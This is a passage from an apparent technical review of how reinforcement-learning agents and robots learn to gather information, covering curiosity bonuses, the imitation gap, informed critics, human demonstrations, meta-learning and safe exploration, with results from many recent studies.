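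In the simplest task, the agent moves a 5 × 5 pixel window around an image to find out whether it contains a circle or a square. Another task uses the same window on photographs from ten classes. In the touch tasks, the agent presses a simulated gel sensor against a plate and has 16 touches to identify a raised digit or estimate its volume. The table compares the results at the end of an episode with those of an agent that moved at random but still learned to predict.

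| Task | SAC | CrossQ | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or square | 97% | 96% | 68% |
| Photograph | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| Digit, by touch | 87% | 89% | 74% |
| Volume, by touch (error) | 0.99 cm³ | 1.05 cm³ | 1.07 cm³ |

Learned movement helped most with the circle and square, where background shading points towards the shape. A fixed sweep across the image reached only 73% because 16 steps were too few to cover it. For volume, learned movement helped very little by the end. An older touch benchmark is a poor test of active perception because the network was almost always right even when it moved randomly. Each object could produce only 1,681 different readings, so the network could memorise them.

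The clearest learned strategy appeared in a task that gave the agent up to 64 touches to find a 24 cm wrench and determine which way it pointed. The CrossQ agent searched in a circle until it touched the handle, which feels much the same in either orientation, and then slid along it to find the open jaw. On average, its final estimates were off by 1.9 cm in position and 13° in orientation. The SAC and random agents did much worse, although Schneider and colleagues had not tuned any of the three for this task.

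In all these tasks, the agent's goal is to predict correctly. Schneider and colleagues also ran one small experiment in which the agent instead had to stay close to squares and away from circles. The CrossQ agent did far better with the prediction loss than with the task reward alone. The loss may have helped by rewarding the agent for gathering information, or by training it to tell the shapes apart. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agent without the loss had neither the reward nor the training.

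Training is slow: the touch tasks took 5 to 10 million steps, and a run of 5 million steps took 40 to 50 hours on a GPU. All training was in simulation, and the sensor's soft gel is hard to simulate accurately enough for use on a real robot.

### Curiosity bonuses

To use a prediction reward, the designer must know which quantity matters and have the right answers available during training. A curiosity bonus requires neither. The agent's total reward becomes

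task reward + β × bonus

where the weight β is the designer's choice. The table describes five common bonuses and what happens to each when the agent watches a screen of random noise.

| Bonus | What the program computes | Watching random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | How badly a learned model predicts the next observation | Stays high |
| Random network distillation (RND) | How badly one network copies the output of a fixed, random one | Stays high while the images are new |
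| Ensemble disagreement | How much the predictions of several models differ | Falls towards zero |
| Information gain | How much an observation changes a belief about how the world works | Falls towards zero |
| Learning progress | How much the model's error has fallen since its last update | Averages about zero |

RND works because the copying network trains only on observations the agent has already made, so it copies badly when an observation is unfamiliar. Recent studies use RND (2018) and the prediction-error bonus (2017) as the older methods for comparison.

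### The noisy-TV problem

An agent given a bonus for prediction error can spend its training watching a noisy television. Suppose the screen flips at random between black (0) and white (1). Even the best possible prediction, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, so the agent keeps earning the bonus however long it watches.

Suppose several models each learn from their own sample of 100 flips. Their predictions cluster around 0.5 with a variance of about 0.25/100, or 0.0025. After 10,000 flips each, the variance is about 0.000025. The screen is as random as before, but the models' predictions nearly match, so the disagreement bonus shrinks toward zero. Information gain falls for the same reason. Researchers call uncertainty "epistemic" if more data can remove it and "aleatoric" if not, and these two bonuses reward only the epistemic kind.

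*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small grid worlds where the agent had no task reward and could trigger random distractions. Agents given prediction error or RND as the bonus almost never completed the tasks by chance. Agents given ensemble disagreement still did, as did those given the paper's own bonus, which approximates information gain by subtracting what earlier steps in the same planned sequence would already reveal. But agents given disagreement plus a separate bonus for novelty within an episode failed again. In a maze, a simulated four-legged robot given disagreement alone also explored less of the maze when there were distractions.

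Limited data may explain part of that loss, since the models' predictions take time to converge. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed an agent reached in a driving task, with and without an action that replaced its observations with noise. Adding that action reduced coverage from 91% to 61% with ensemble disagreement, from 46% to 28% with RND, and from 77% to 67% with the learning-progress bonus that the paper proposes. Learning progress lost the least coverage, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between its own runs, and it covered less than disagreement when there was no noise.

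### Why the finished agent may not look

By the end of training, the agent has seen most of the training world many times, so the curiosity bonus has usually faded. The finished policy follows the best route found in training, with no bonus for exploring. In a building where the door is always locked, curiosity could lead the delivery robot to discover the key, and it would then simply take the key every time.

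Varying whether the door is locked doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose it is locked at random in 30% of training episodes. Once the ensemble has been trained on enough calls to the porter, every model predicts a 30% chance of hearing "locked". The models agree, so the disagreement bonus for calling is zero, even though the robot still doesn't know whether today's door is locked. For the ensemble, the porter's answer is as random as the television screen. But the robot can act on the porter's answer, and the bonus doesn't take that into account.

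A bonus that gives no reward for noise can also give none for facts that a deployed robot needs to check. A reward for predicting today's lock does not have this gap, because the lock's entropy is high again at the start of every episode. A prediction-error bonus would also keep rewarding the call, but it would reward watching television too.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) draws the same distinction between information and its value. An hour of random television contains a lot of information in the technical sense but has no value. Ruling out an empty part of a maze is valuable because it leaves less to search.

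### A drone that saw more but did not arrive more often

Malczyk and colleagues tested a bonus on their most successful drone, which had a movable camera and a small map of recent readings. They divided the space into small cubes and gave the drone an extra reward for every cube it saw for the first time. During training, the program counted these cubes on a complete map that the drone did not receive.

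With 30 obstacles, the share of the space that the drone saw rose from 43.4% to 63.4%. The share of flights that reached the goal fell from 95.4% to 94.3%, and the share that crashed rose from 2.6% to 2.9%. Success was also slightly lower with 10 and 20 obstacles. In a simulated train station, the drone saw about 61% of the scene instead of 47.5%, again with a similar success rate.

Malczyk and colleagues conclude that the bonus improves the drone's awareness of its surroundings without compromising navigation. Seeing more may be worthwhile in itself when a drone is searching a damaged building, but the results show no benefit for a drone that only has to reach its destination. The differences in success are too small to show that the bonus did harm, especially as the paper gives no margin of error.

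A likely reason is that the bonus is the same for every cube. The drone earns as much for seeing a corner of the ceiling behind it as for seeing the gap it is about to fly through, and it was already finding most of the important gaps without a bonus. In a real T-shaped corridor, the drone with the bonus looked down the side branch before turning. Malczyk and colleagues compared it there only with a fixed-camera drone, so the flight doesn't show whether a drone with a movable camera and no bonus would have looked too.

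### When the task reward is too rare

Bonuses are easier to justify when an untrained agent almost never succeeds. If a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the robot succeeds, it gets the same task reward whatever it does, so it can't learn from that reward which choices are better. LEAP avoided this problem with a steady reward for progress and starting points close to the goal, but some tasks allow neither.

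The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a standard example because the player must complete a long sequence of moves before scoring. Hou and colleagues report that an agent with their learning-progress bonus reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while one with RND needed about 50 million. Their bonus shrank as the agent learned the areas it could reach, then jumped when the agent entered a new one.

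The form of the bonus affects whether the agent later focuses on the task. Lidayan and colleagues tested an agent on 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When they based the bonus on the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. When they rewarded variety in its last ten pulls, it kept leaving the right lever to try others, because switching earned a higher combined reward.

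### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The lever count worked because Lidayan and colleagues did not add it to the reward directly. They used it as a potential, a score φ for everything the agent has experienced so far, and made the bonus at each step

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is the agent's history up to step t. Over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, as in LEAP's progress reward, and the discounted bonuses add up to

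γᵀφ(h_T) − φ(h₀)

If φ is bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero over a long run. The second part is the same for every policy, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Expected information gain fits this form when γ is 1, with certainty as the potential. An agent that becomes certain, forgets and finds out again gets no net bonus from the repetition.

When training consists of short episodes, the first part doesn't shrink away by itself. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the problem eventually disappears if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, as with the number of levers tried. They tested this with a car in a valley that has to back up one slope to build enough speed to climb the other. When given a direct bonus for distance from the valley floor, the car learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as the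 potential neither helped nor hurt. When the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

This protection has a downside for early information gathering. If heavy discounting makes a robot's call to the porter not worthwhile, skipping the call is still the best policy after a potential-based bonus is added. The bonus can help training find early checks that are already worthwhile, but it can't make the call worthwhile. To do that, the designer has to change the discount factor or the task reward, or accept a bonus that changes what the agent is trying to do.

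### Choosing what to reward

The safest quantity to reward is the one the next decision depends on. *SEA* (2025) trains an agent to explore buildings while a network fills in the unseen parts of its map. The predicted map could grow indefinitely, so rewarding its size alone would be meaningless. The agent therefore also gets a reward when more of the map is correct.

Even when they measure information about the right quantity, bits are a poor measure of usefulness. When the delivery robot could take the key as a precaution, the porter's answer was most useful if the door had a one-in-six chance of being locked. The answer removes only 0.65 bits of uncertainty at those odds, compared with 1 bit at even odds, so a reward for bits would most encourage the robot to call the porter at even odds, where the answer is less useful.

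Sometimes a designer can't name in advance the quantity an agent should learn about. Sharafeldin and colleagues' agent examined images in small patches and chose where to look by reducing uncertainty about its own learned summary of the image, without being told that the images would later be classified. A separate classifier then learned well from those summaries with relatively few examples. This approach is more likely to work when most of the uncertainty is relevant to the later task, as with an image of a single digit, than in a building full of irrelevant detail.

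### Setting the weight

If the weight β is too high, the agent will spend steps getting answers it can't use. If the door has a 30% chance of being locked, the porter's answer removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and the call takes the equivalent of 2 steps. Any bonus above about 2.3 steps per bit therefore makes the robot call, even when a spare key beside the door makes the answer irrelevant.

Recent work on language models that ask questions or read documents balances the two rewards in several ways. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) caps the reward for any one question, so that one very productive question does not dominate training, and penalizes questions that make no progress. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) rewards the expected information from the first question and the outcome over three questions. It rescales both rewards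 so that neither is larger just because it covers more questions.

The number of future steps a reward accounts for also matters. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards each reading step by how much it raises the log probability of the right answer under a frozen copy of the model. It doesn't add rewards from later steps, so a document that becomes useful only in combination with the next one may receive little reward, like a single listen in the tiger problem. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* adds an estimate of what each question will make possible later. All such rewards depend on a good predictor. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, identifies the main limitation of a closely related method as its need for a reliable estimate of success at every step.

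A designer can also start with a high bonus weight and gradually reduce it to zero. If the agent stops looking as the weight falls, the task reward was not enough to sustain the habit. The looks may have been useless, or useful only to an agent with a longer horizon. Comparing success before and after the change helps to distinguish these cases.

### Signs that the agent is collecting useless information

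Rising coverage without rising success is a warning sign. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gives an example from a four-room maze where one room produced a random reading at every step. An agent with an RND bonus covered 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for an agent trained towards a goal by another method. But each random reading counted as a new state, and the RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. The noise reduced its success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

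Joseph and colleagues found the same problem without noise. Two of their comparison methods spread the agent's visits most evenly over the available states, but only one clearly increased successes, and only in one task.

A bonus that stays high in one place throughout training is another bad sign, since surprise should fade if the agent can learn to predict what it sees there. It is also a bad sign if the agent keeps looking after it has all the information it needs to act. The designer can test for both problems by replacing what the agent sees during its extra looks with observations from another episode. If the agent succeeds just as often, it was not using the information.

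## Using demonstrations, extra training information and varied tasks

A robot has to gather information to learn how to use it, but gathering it brings no benefit until the robot has learned. Suppose the porter answers the delivery robot's calls with a code word that the robot doesn't yet understand. The calls don't help the robot, so training makes them rarer. If the robot calls in one episode in a hundred and the door is locked 30% of the time, it hears the word for "locked" in three episodes in a thousand. Even then, it discovers that the word is useful only if it happens to fetch the key.

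Designers can reward a robot for gaining information. They can also give the training program facts that the robot lacks, show the robot how someone else searches, or train it on many tasks that each begin with something to find out.

### Copying an expert who already knows the answer

The easiest way to use extra information is to train an expert that has it, then train the robot to copy the expert. But the expert, like LEAP's robot with true maps, never learns to search, so the robot can't learn to search by copying it.

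In the corridor, an expert that knows the state of the lock fetches the key in 30% of episodes and never calls the porter. Every episode looks the same to the robot at the start, so it can copy the expert no more closely than by fetching the key in a random 30% of episodes. With the earlier penalties, 4 for taking the key and 20 extra steps for going back, this robot loses 6.2 on average. It would lose 4 by always taking the key and 3.2 by calling first.

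More training would not close the gap. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP* (no relation to the walking robot), split the average copying error into two parts:

E[KL(T‖p)] = E[KL(T‖T̄)] + E[KL(T̄‖p)]

T is the expert's choice, p is the student's, and T̄ is the expert's average choice over all situations that look alike to the student. Training can reduce the last term to zero, but the term before it stays until the student gets more information. In the corridor, that remaining term is 0.88 bits, which equals the robot's uncertainty about the lock.

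Researchers call this problem the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with an agent in the middle of a row of cells and a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. A student that can see only nearby cells should pick a direction, walk until it can see that end, and turn round if the goal isn't there. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, this takes 19 steps on average. But the expert goes left and right equally often, so the student learns to step either way at random until it sees an end, which takes 91 steps on average.

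Models that answer questions about pictures can similarly lose the habit of looking closely. Dai and colleagues examined four small models that other groups had trained to copy a teacher. The teacher saw an enlarged crop containing the answer, while the students saw the whole picture. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, and the four students used it on 7% to 59%. Access to the tool raised the original model's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points but lowered the students' accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The students also agreed with false claims about pictures 14 to 28 points more often than the original model did.

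Teachers of text-only models can pass on the same overconfidence. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) explains that a teacher given strong hints expresses little uncertainty, which can make its student worse at reasoning under uncertainty. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length, but the same information helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

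A teacher that already knows the answer can still teach a student to gather information if its demonstrations include gathering information. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), the teacher uses the correct answer and the hidden measurements to choose which measurement the student should take next. The student can't see either, so it can't copy the teacher perfectly. For example, the teacher might choose a blood test for 60% of the patients who look alike so far and a scan for the rest. A student that makes the same choice for all of these patients can match the teacher at most 60% of the time. But both choices are measurements, so the student gathers information even when its choice differs from the teacher's.

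Dai and colleagues' remedy also trains the model directly on where to look, by rewarding it when the area it zooms in on overlaps the teacher's crop. The model learns when to zoom from how often it fails without zooming. It used the zoom tool on 87% of questions and averaged 82.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for the basic copying method. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of overlap, the model zoomed in on the right area only 43% of the time, down from 79%. The whole picture stayed visible, so the model could often answer correctly after a useless zoom. Even with the full remedy, the model agreed with false claims 10 points more often than the original model did.

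### Giving the extra information to the critic

Another approach gives the extra information only to the critic, the part of the training program that estimates future reward. LEAP, for example, gave its critic the true map. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained real robots this way, using a method called asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR).

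Training begins with a few dozen to a few hundred recorded attempts, which may be poor. Extra sensors record where the target was. Two critic networks then learn from the recordings. Q(s, z, a) estimates the future reward after action a, and V(s, z) estimates the average over the actions the robot tends to take. Here s is the true state and z is the robot's own summary of what it has observed. The difference between them, A = Q − V, is the action's advantage. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage, by maximising the average of

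exp(A(s, z, a) / β) · log π(a | z)

where π(a | z) is the probability that the policy chooses a, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. The robot can then practise, add its new attempts to the data and repeat the process. The finished policy needs only z.

The critic differs from an informed expert because it scores a robot that doesn't know whether the door is locked. An expert that knows the lock's state loses 2 by calling the porter, whatever the state is. A robot that doesn't know and rarely calls gains 18 from a call at the start if the door is locked and loses 2 if it is open, again assuming that the robot takes the key only if it knows the key is needed. The average gain is 0.3 × 18 − 0.7 × 2 = 4, which matches the value calculated earlier. A critic given both the lock's state and what the robot has heard can credit the call correctly in each episode, while one given only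 the robot's observations has to estimate the benefit from a noisy average.

Critics usually learn from their own estimates for the next step. Hu and colleagues show that an uninformed critic trained this way can also converge on the wrong values if the robot's summary leaves out something important. Adding the true state to the critic's input removes this error.

However, the exponential weighting can favour an action with a small chance of a large gain, even if the action gains nothing on average. Suppose an action gains 18 in one episode in ten and loses 2 in the others. With β at 10, its average weight is 1.34, while an action that never makes any difference has a weight of 1. A larger β reduces this bias but makes each update smaller.

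Hu and colleagues compared AAWR with copying an expert in a simulation where a robot arm had to find and lift a cube. Its wrist camera had a narrow view, and it got a reward only for lifting the cube. The copying robot levelled off at 80% success. It had learned to head for the middle of the table, which failed when the cube was in a corner out of view. The AAWR robot learned to scan the table first and reached nearly 100%. Its starting demonstrations came from a script that went straight to the cube, so it had to discover scanning through practice, which took up to 900,000 steps.

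In the real search tasks, a robot arm searched cluttered shelves for a toy pineapple or duck. When an object detector found the toy, a general-purpose robot policy called π₀ took over and tried to grasp it. The table gives a search score out of 100 for spotting, approaching and staying fixed on the toy, followed by the percentage of trials that ended in a grasp.

| Task | AAWR | Uninformed critic | Copying successes | Fixed search |
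|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, pineapple | 92, 44% | 80, 0% | 30, 20% | 64, 44% |
| Bookshelf, duck | 81, 44% | 63, 17% | 48, 17% | 96, 22% |
| Shelf and cabinet | 78, 40% | 52, 10% | 28, 15% | 53, 45% |
| Two shelves and cabinet | 73, 50% | 33, 40% | 32, 15% | 78, 30% |

The informed critic helped in all four tasks, though the standard errors on AAWR's grasping rates were 11 to 17 percentage points. The fixed search, which visited every hiding place in order, was about as successful as AAWR at finding the toy, but it took 105 to 297 steps compared with AAWR's 27 to 46. π₀ alone grasped the toy in 10% to 33% of trials.

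These robots learned entirely from recordings and were rewarded for getting a good view of the toy. The shelf tasks therefore don't test whether an informed critic can assign credit to a look that helps only later. The cube simulation is better evidence that it can.

In a separate real-world task, a robot arm had to pick up a sweet knowing only the sweet's starting position and the positions of its own joints. After about 20 minutes of practice, AAWR succeeded in 89% of trials and the uninformed version in 55%. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. In the hardest shelf task, replacing 195 mixed demonstrations with 50 by one skilled operator raised AAWR's grasping rate from 20% to 50%.

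### Learning from people who have to search

People routinely search without being asked to, and video from head-mounted cameras records how they do it. Li, Qiao and colleagues (*Act, Sense, Act*, 2026) used 22 hours of such video to train a wheeled humanoid robot, mostly footage of people cooking, with some of bicycle repair and Covid tests. The recordings include head and hand positions, so the robot can learn where people looked as well as what they did.

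The program first converts human and robot movements to a common form. It measures head and wrist positions relative to where the head started, and converts the distance between thumb and fingers into the width of a gripper. The model then learns in three stages. It learns to recognise when a person has found enough information to move on to the next part of a task, then to predict head and hand movements, and finally to control the robot by training on recordings of it. When the finished model classifies a search as complete, the program switches its instruction from finding the object to handling it.

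Li and colleagues had to prevent their operators from becoming informed experts, because an operator who knew that the croissant was on the left would have turned left without searching. The operator could see nothing while another person hid the target. The robot's camera feed appeared in the operator's headset only when the recording began, so the operator had to search as the robot would.

The robot searched for a croissant, a dustbin, a bottle in a cabinet and a cylinder under one of two bowls. In a fifth task, it had to pull a distant peg closer before placing a ring on it. The table gives its average results over 150 trials, with each failed search counted as 1,000 seconds.

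| Human video | Robot recordings per task | Success | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 hours | 42.7% | 329 s |
| 11 hours | 3.7 hours | 72.0% | 144 s |
| 22 hours | 3.7 hours | 87.3% | 93 s |
| 22 hours | 0.9 hours | 83.3% | 98 s |

The human video clearly reduced the need for robot recordings. It may have improved the robot's handling of objects as well as its searching, but the shorter search times suggest that at least part of the gain came from searching. The robot also relied on memory, as its success rate fell from 83.3% to 40.7% without the last five seconds of observations.

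Four other robot-learning methods succeeded in at most 16.7% of trials. Some of them only appeared to be searching. One often turned its head to the same side and succeeded when the target happened to be there.

The targets had only two or three possible locations, and the operators followed set routines, such as lifting the right-hand bowl first. The results show that a robot can learn a search routine and stop when it finds the target, but not whether it can work out how to search an unfamiliar kind of hiding place or tell when a search isn't worth the time.

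### Copying a driver who slows for every van

For dangerous situations, a designer can write the expert's behaviour by hand. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. They inserted the pedestrians and vehicles into 3D reconstructions of real streets and generated the camera views along the expert's route.

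The expert slows to 4 m/s before reaching the parked vehicle. When a pedestrian appears, it waits half a second, brakes and stops about a metre short. In the hardest cases the pedestrian appears 4.4 m ahead, which is far enough to stop from 4 m/s but not from 8 m/s.

Each scene has a matched control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The expert slows in the control too, then drives on. The two scenes look the same until the pedestrian appears, and the expert drives the same way in both until then, so the student can copy it exactly. An expert that slowed only when it knew a pedestrian was there would recreate the imitation gap. The controls teach the student to drive on after slowing if no pedestrian appears, though they can't teach it which parked vehicles hide one.

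Luo and colleagues trained the model in rounds. After each round, they measured how often it failed at four levels of difficulty and generated new scenes roughly in proportion to the failure rates. If the rates were 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, the levels would make up about 57%, 29%, 10% and 5% of the new scenes, because every level keeps a small minimum share. Recordings of ordinary driving made up 80% of the training mix so that the model would not lose its ability to drive.

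The table gives results for two driving models before and after five rounds. In this test, the expert drove and the researchers checked the path each model would have taken.

| Behaviour | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the pedestrian | 26% → 58% | 39% → 77% |
| Slows before the parked vehicle | 10% → 58% | 30% → 63% |
| Brakes more when the pedestrian appears | 9% → 12% | 5% → 19% |
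| Brakes unnecessarily in the control | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

Both models learned to anticipate much better than to react, the opposite of LatentDriver's result with OnCue's training examples. One reason may be that slowing early appears in both kinds of scene, while braking for a pedestrian appears in only one. The braking test is also strict because it uses only the first moment the pedestrian is visible, although a third model passed it 55% of the time.

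Without the matched controls, ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian 94% of the time, compared with 75% at the same stage of training with them. It did so by braking almost everywhere. Judging by collisions alone would have made it look like the better driver, but in scenes with no pedestrian it covered 22% of the expert's distance, compared with 67% with the controls.

Copying also has a problem that appears only when the student drives, because small errors lead it into situations that the expert never faced. In a simulation where AutoVLA did the driving, the same training raised its pedestrian collisions from 36% to 75% of runs. Luo and colleagues then let each model drive and had the expert supply the correct plan from wherever the model ended up. Two rounds of this cut AutoVLA's collisions to 12% of runs and raised the share in which it passed safely to 79%.

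They also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a track with a pedestrian dummy. It passed safely in 1 of 5 trials before training, in 4 of 5 after the five rounds, and in 2 of 5 after the further rounds in which it drove itself. The best version had a median speed of 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 4.0 m/s for the original. But its median lowest speed in the control trials was 3.9 m/s. If the scenes looked identical until the dummy appeared, the car should have slowed just as much in both kinds of trial. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only five trials of each kind, or the car may have detected some sign of the dummy earlier than the researchers recorded. The track results are therefore weak evidence that the car slowed because of the parked vehicle alone.

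### Learning to explore first in each new task

A third remedy is to train on so many different tasks that no fixed answer works. In meta-reinforcement learning, the program picks a task, lets the agent keep its memory across several attempts, and then picks another task. The agent's score is its total over all the attempts.

Suppose a parcel is behind one of four doors, and in each attempt the robot can either open one door or read a directory. With a single attempt, guessing scores 0.25 on average and reading scores 0. With three attempts in the same building, reading first scores 2, while trying new doors until it finds the parcel and then reopening that door scores 1.5 on average. The extra attempts give the robot a reason to read the directory without any bonus for information.

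RL² (2016) is the simplest version. A network with memory receives everything that has happened since the task began, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its weights. VariBAD (2019) adds a separate network that learns to predict what will happen in the current task, which gives the policy an approximate belief about the task it is in. Both can represent the best way to explore, but they learn to explore and to use the results at the same time, so they can get stuck, as RL² did on the slot machines.

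DREAM, from *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, separates the two. During training, every task has an identification number. One policy receives a code z computed from the number and learns to do the task without exploring. A penalty on the amount of information in z makes it drop whatever the policy doesn't need, so in a kitchen it would keep the location of the ingredients and lose the colour of the walls. A second policy learns to explore so that a predictor q can recover z from what it has observed. Its reward at each step is

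log q(z | observations after the step) − log q(z | observations before) − c

where c is a small penalty for taking time. This is a prediction reward, but the program has learned for itself what to predict. In a new task there is no useful number, so the agent explores, predicts z and passes it to the first policy.

In one test, an agent could reach its goal faster by taking the right coloured bus, and a map showed where each bus went. DREAM learned to visit the map first. A variant of RL² did no better than an agent that never explored, and VariBAD eventually reached the same result. In a 3D building, only DREAM learned to read the sign it needed. For a simplified problem, the paper proves that RL² needs more training than DREAM, and that the gap grows exponentially with the number of exploratory steps.

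However, DREAM's first attempt at each task doesn't count towards the score, while the delivery robot usually gets one run at a door and its battery use counts from the start. DREAM also rewards gathering all the information the first policy uses, minus a small time penalty, even if some of it barely improves the result.

Recent work applies the same idea to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train an agent over several attempts at a task and use the reflections it writes between attempts as its memory. The agent adapted better to harder and unfamiliar tasks than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *MAGE* (2026) extends this to games against other agents, where the agent has to find out how its opponent plays, and reports that its agents also adapt to opponents they have never met.

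### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed critic | Recorded attempts or practice, with extra sensors | The robot sometimes tries a useful look | Nothing to credit if it never looks |
| Demonstrations | Hours of human searching, or a scripted expert | The expert doesn't act on facts the robot lacks | Copies a routine where it isn't needed, or drifts into unfamiliar situations |
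| Varied tasks | Many related tasks, with several attempts at each | New tasks resemble the old ones | Settles for not exploring, or explores for too long |

Demonstrations are probably best for a real robot with little time to practise, since a few hours of recordings can include searches that the robot would almost never discover by trial and error. If the designer can add sensors during training, an informed critic can then pick out the best parts of those recordings, as it did in the shelf tasks. Varied tasks are easiest to provide in simulation or for software agents, because repeating a task there takes few resources.

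The methods also have different effects when the hazard becomes rarer. A robot that has copied a hundred calls to the porter will keep calling in a building where 5% of the doors are locked, although with the earlier penalties a call is worthwhile only when 10% to 50% of doors are locked. An informed critic can correct the habit if the robot retrains in the new building. A robot that has trained in many buildings, some with few locked doors and some with many, could learn to call for the first few days and then stop.

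## Keeping the agent safe while it is still uncertain

Some ways of reducing uncertainty are dangerous. A warehouse robot can learn how slippery the floor is by braking hard, but on ice it may slide into a shelf. Other information comes too late. A car may have to pass a parked van before its cameras can show whether a child is standing behind it. In both cases the agent has to act safely on what it already believes.

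### Learning which action is cautious

Designers usually tell an agent what is safe, for example by listing the states it must avoid, but this covers only the hazards they thought of. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021; journal version 2025) asked whether an agent could work out for itself which action was cautious in a situation unlike any in its training.

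In the 2021 preprint's first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing instead. No digit is correct for these pictures, so the agent should ask for help. An agent that relies on a single network's reward estimates does so less than 2% of the time, because only one of its ten unfounded estimates for the digits has to exceed 0.25 for it to name a digit instead.

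The paper's remedy is to train 2,000 networks on the same digits from different random starting weights. Their predictions are similar for digits but often differ for boots. The program repeatedly draws N networks, finds the k that predict the least reward for the current policy, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward those k predict. If k equals N, this raises the average prediction of all the networks drawn. If k is 1 and N is 20, it raises the lowest of the 20 predictions.

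Suppose half the networks predict a reward of 0.9 for calling a boot a "3", the other half predict 0, and all of them predict 0 for the other digits. The average prediction for "3" is 0.45, which is higher than the reward for asking for help, but the lowest prediction is 0, which is not. All the networks predict the same reward for asking for help, the eleventh action, because it earned the same in every training example, so the designer doesn't have to label it as safe.

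When the agent planned for the most pessimistic of twenty networks, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of a set of handwritten letters. The letters it tried to read looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". When it made one plan for all the pictures together, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothing, because the program picked the network that was most pessimistic on average, and that network could still be optimistic about individual pictures.

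The later tasks make the cautious action harder to recognise. In the second task, the agent can't ask for help. Naming digit *a* earns *a* + 1 if correct and loses (*a* + 2)/9 if not. An agent that guesses blindly loses 0.1 on average whichever digit it names, but naming "0" risks 0.22 to win 1, while naming "9" risks 1.22 to win 10. When shown clothing, the more pessimistic agents named lower digits. In the third task, asking for help is worthwhile only when a signal in the input shows that help is available. The pessimistic agents asked much more often than the others when the signal was on, and made low-stakes guesses when it was off.

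The last task is a small driving game in which the car sees two spaces ahead but can travel three per turn. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one carries a penalty that grows with speed. After training, obstacles appear on the road. Some networks predict the penalty for these new obstacles and others don't. Agents that planned with the pessimistic predictions drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while those that planned with the average prediction almost always drove at full speed.

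In these examples, the agent acts cautiously but does not probe to learn more. Asking for help with a picture earns 0.25 but tells the agent nothing, and it couldn't use an answer later because each picture is a separate decision. In the driving game, the program fixes the policy before the car sets off, and the car never learns whether hitting an obstacle on the road is harmful. The method also assumes that the agent knows how the new world behaves, including how often obstacles appear, and is uncertain only about how bad a collision would be. A driver passing a van, by contrast, knows that hitting a child would be terrible but not whether a child is there.

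This kind of caution requires enough training data. When the researchers trained the networks on 1% of the digits, with slightly noisy rewards, pessimistic planning made the agent no more likely to ask for help. The networks had not yet learned that the eleventh action always earns about the same reward.

### Probing with a way back

An agent that always takes the safe option may never learn that there is no danger, as in the turn-off phenomenon. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner that is allowed to abstain from risky choices can explore cautiously and still improve, with a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

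*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) allows a robot to probe only if it can return to a plan that the program has already verified. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further and adds a racing test.

The robot starts with a range for some unknown quantity, such as tyre grip, and a limit on outside disturbances. Each time it replans, the program computes a backup plan that is safe for every value in the range. It then proposes probes of several lengths, each of which would narrow the range and end back on the backup plan. The robot's actual path depends on the unknown quantity, so the program surrounds each planned path with a "tube" containing every path the robot might follow. It accepts a probe only if three conditions hold:

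- The whole tube stays inside the safe region, and the robot never needs more force or steering than it has.
- At the end of the probe, its tube lies inside the backup plan's tube.
- Cost of earlier probes + max(0, J_probe − J_backup) ≤ B

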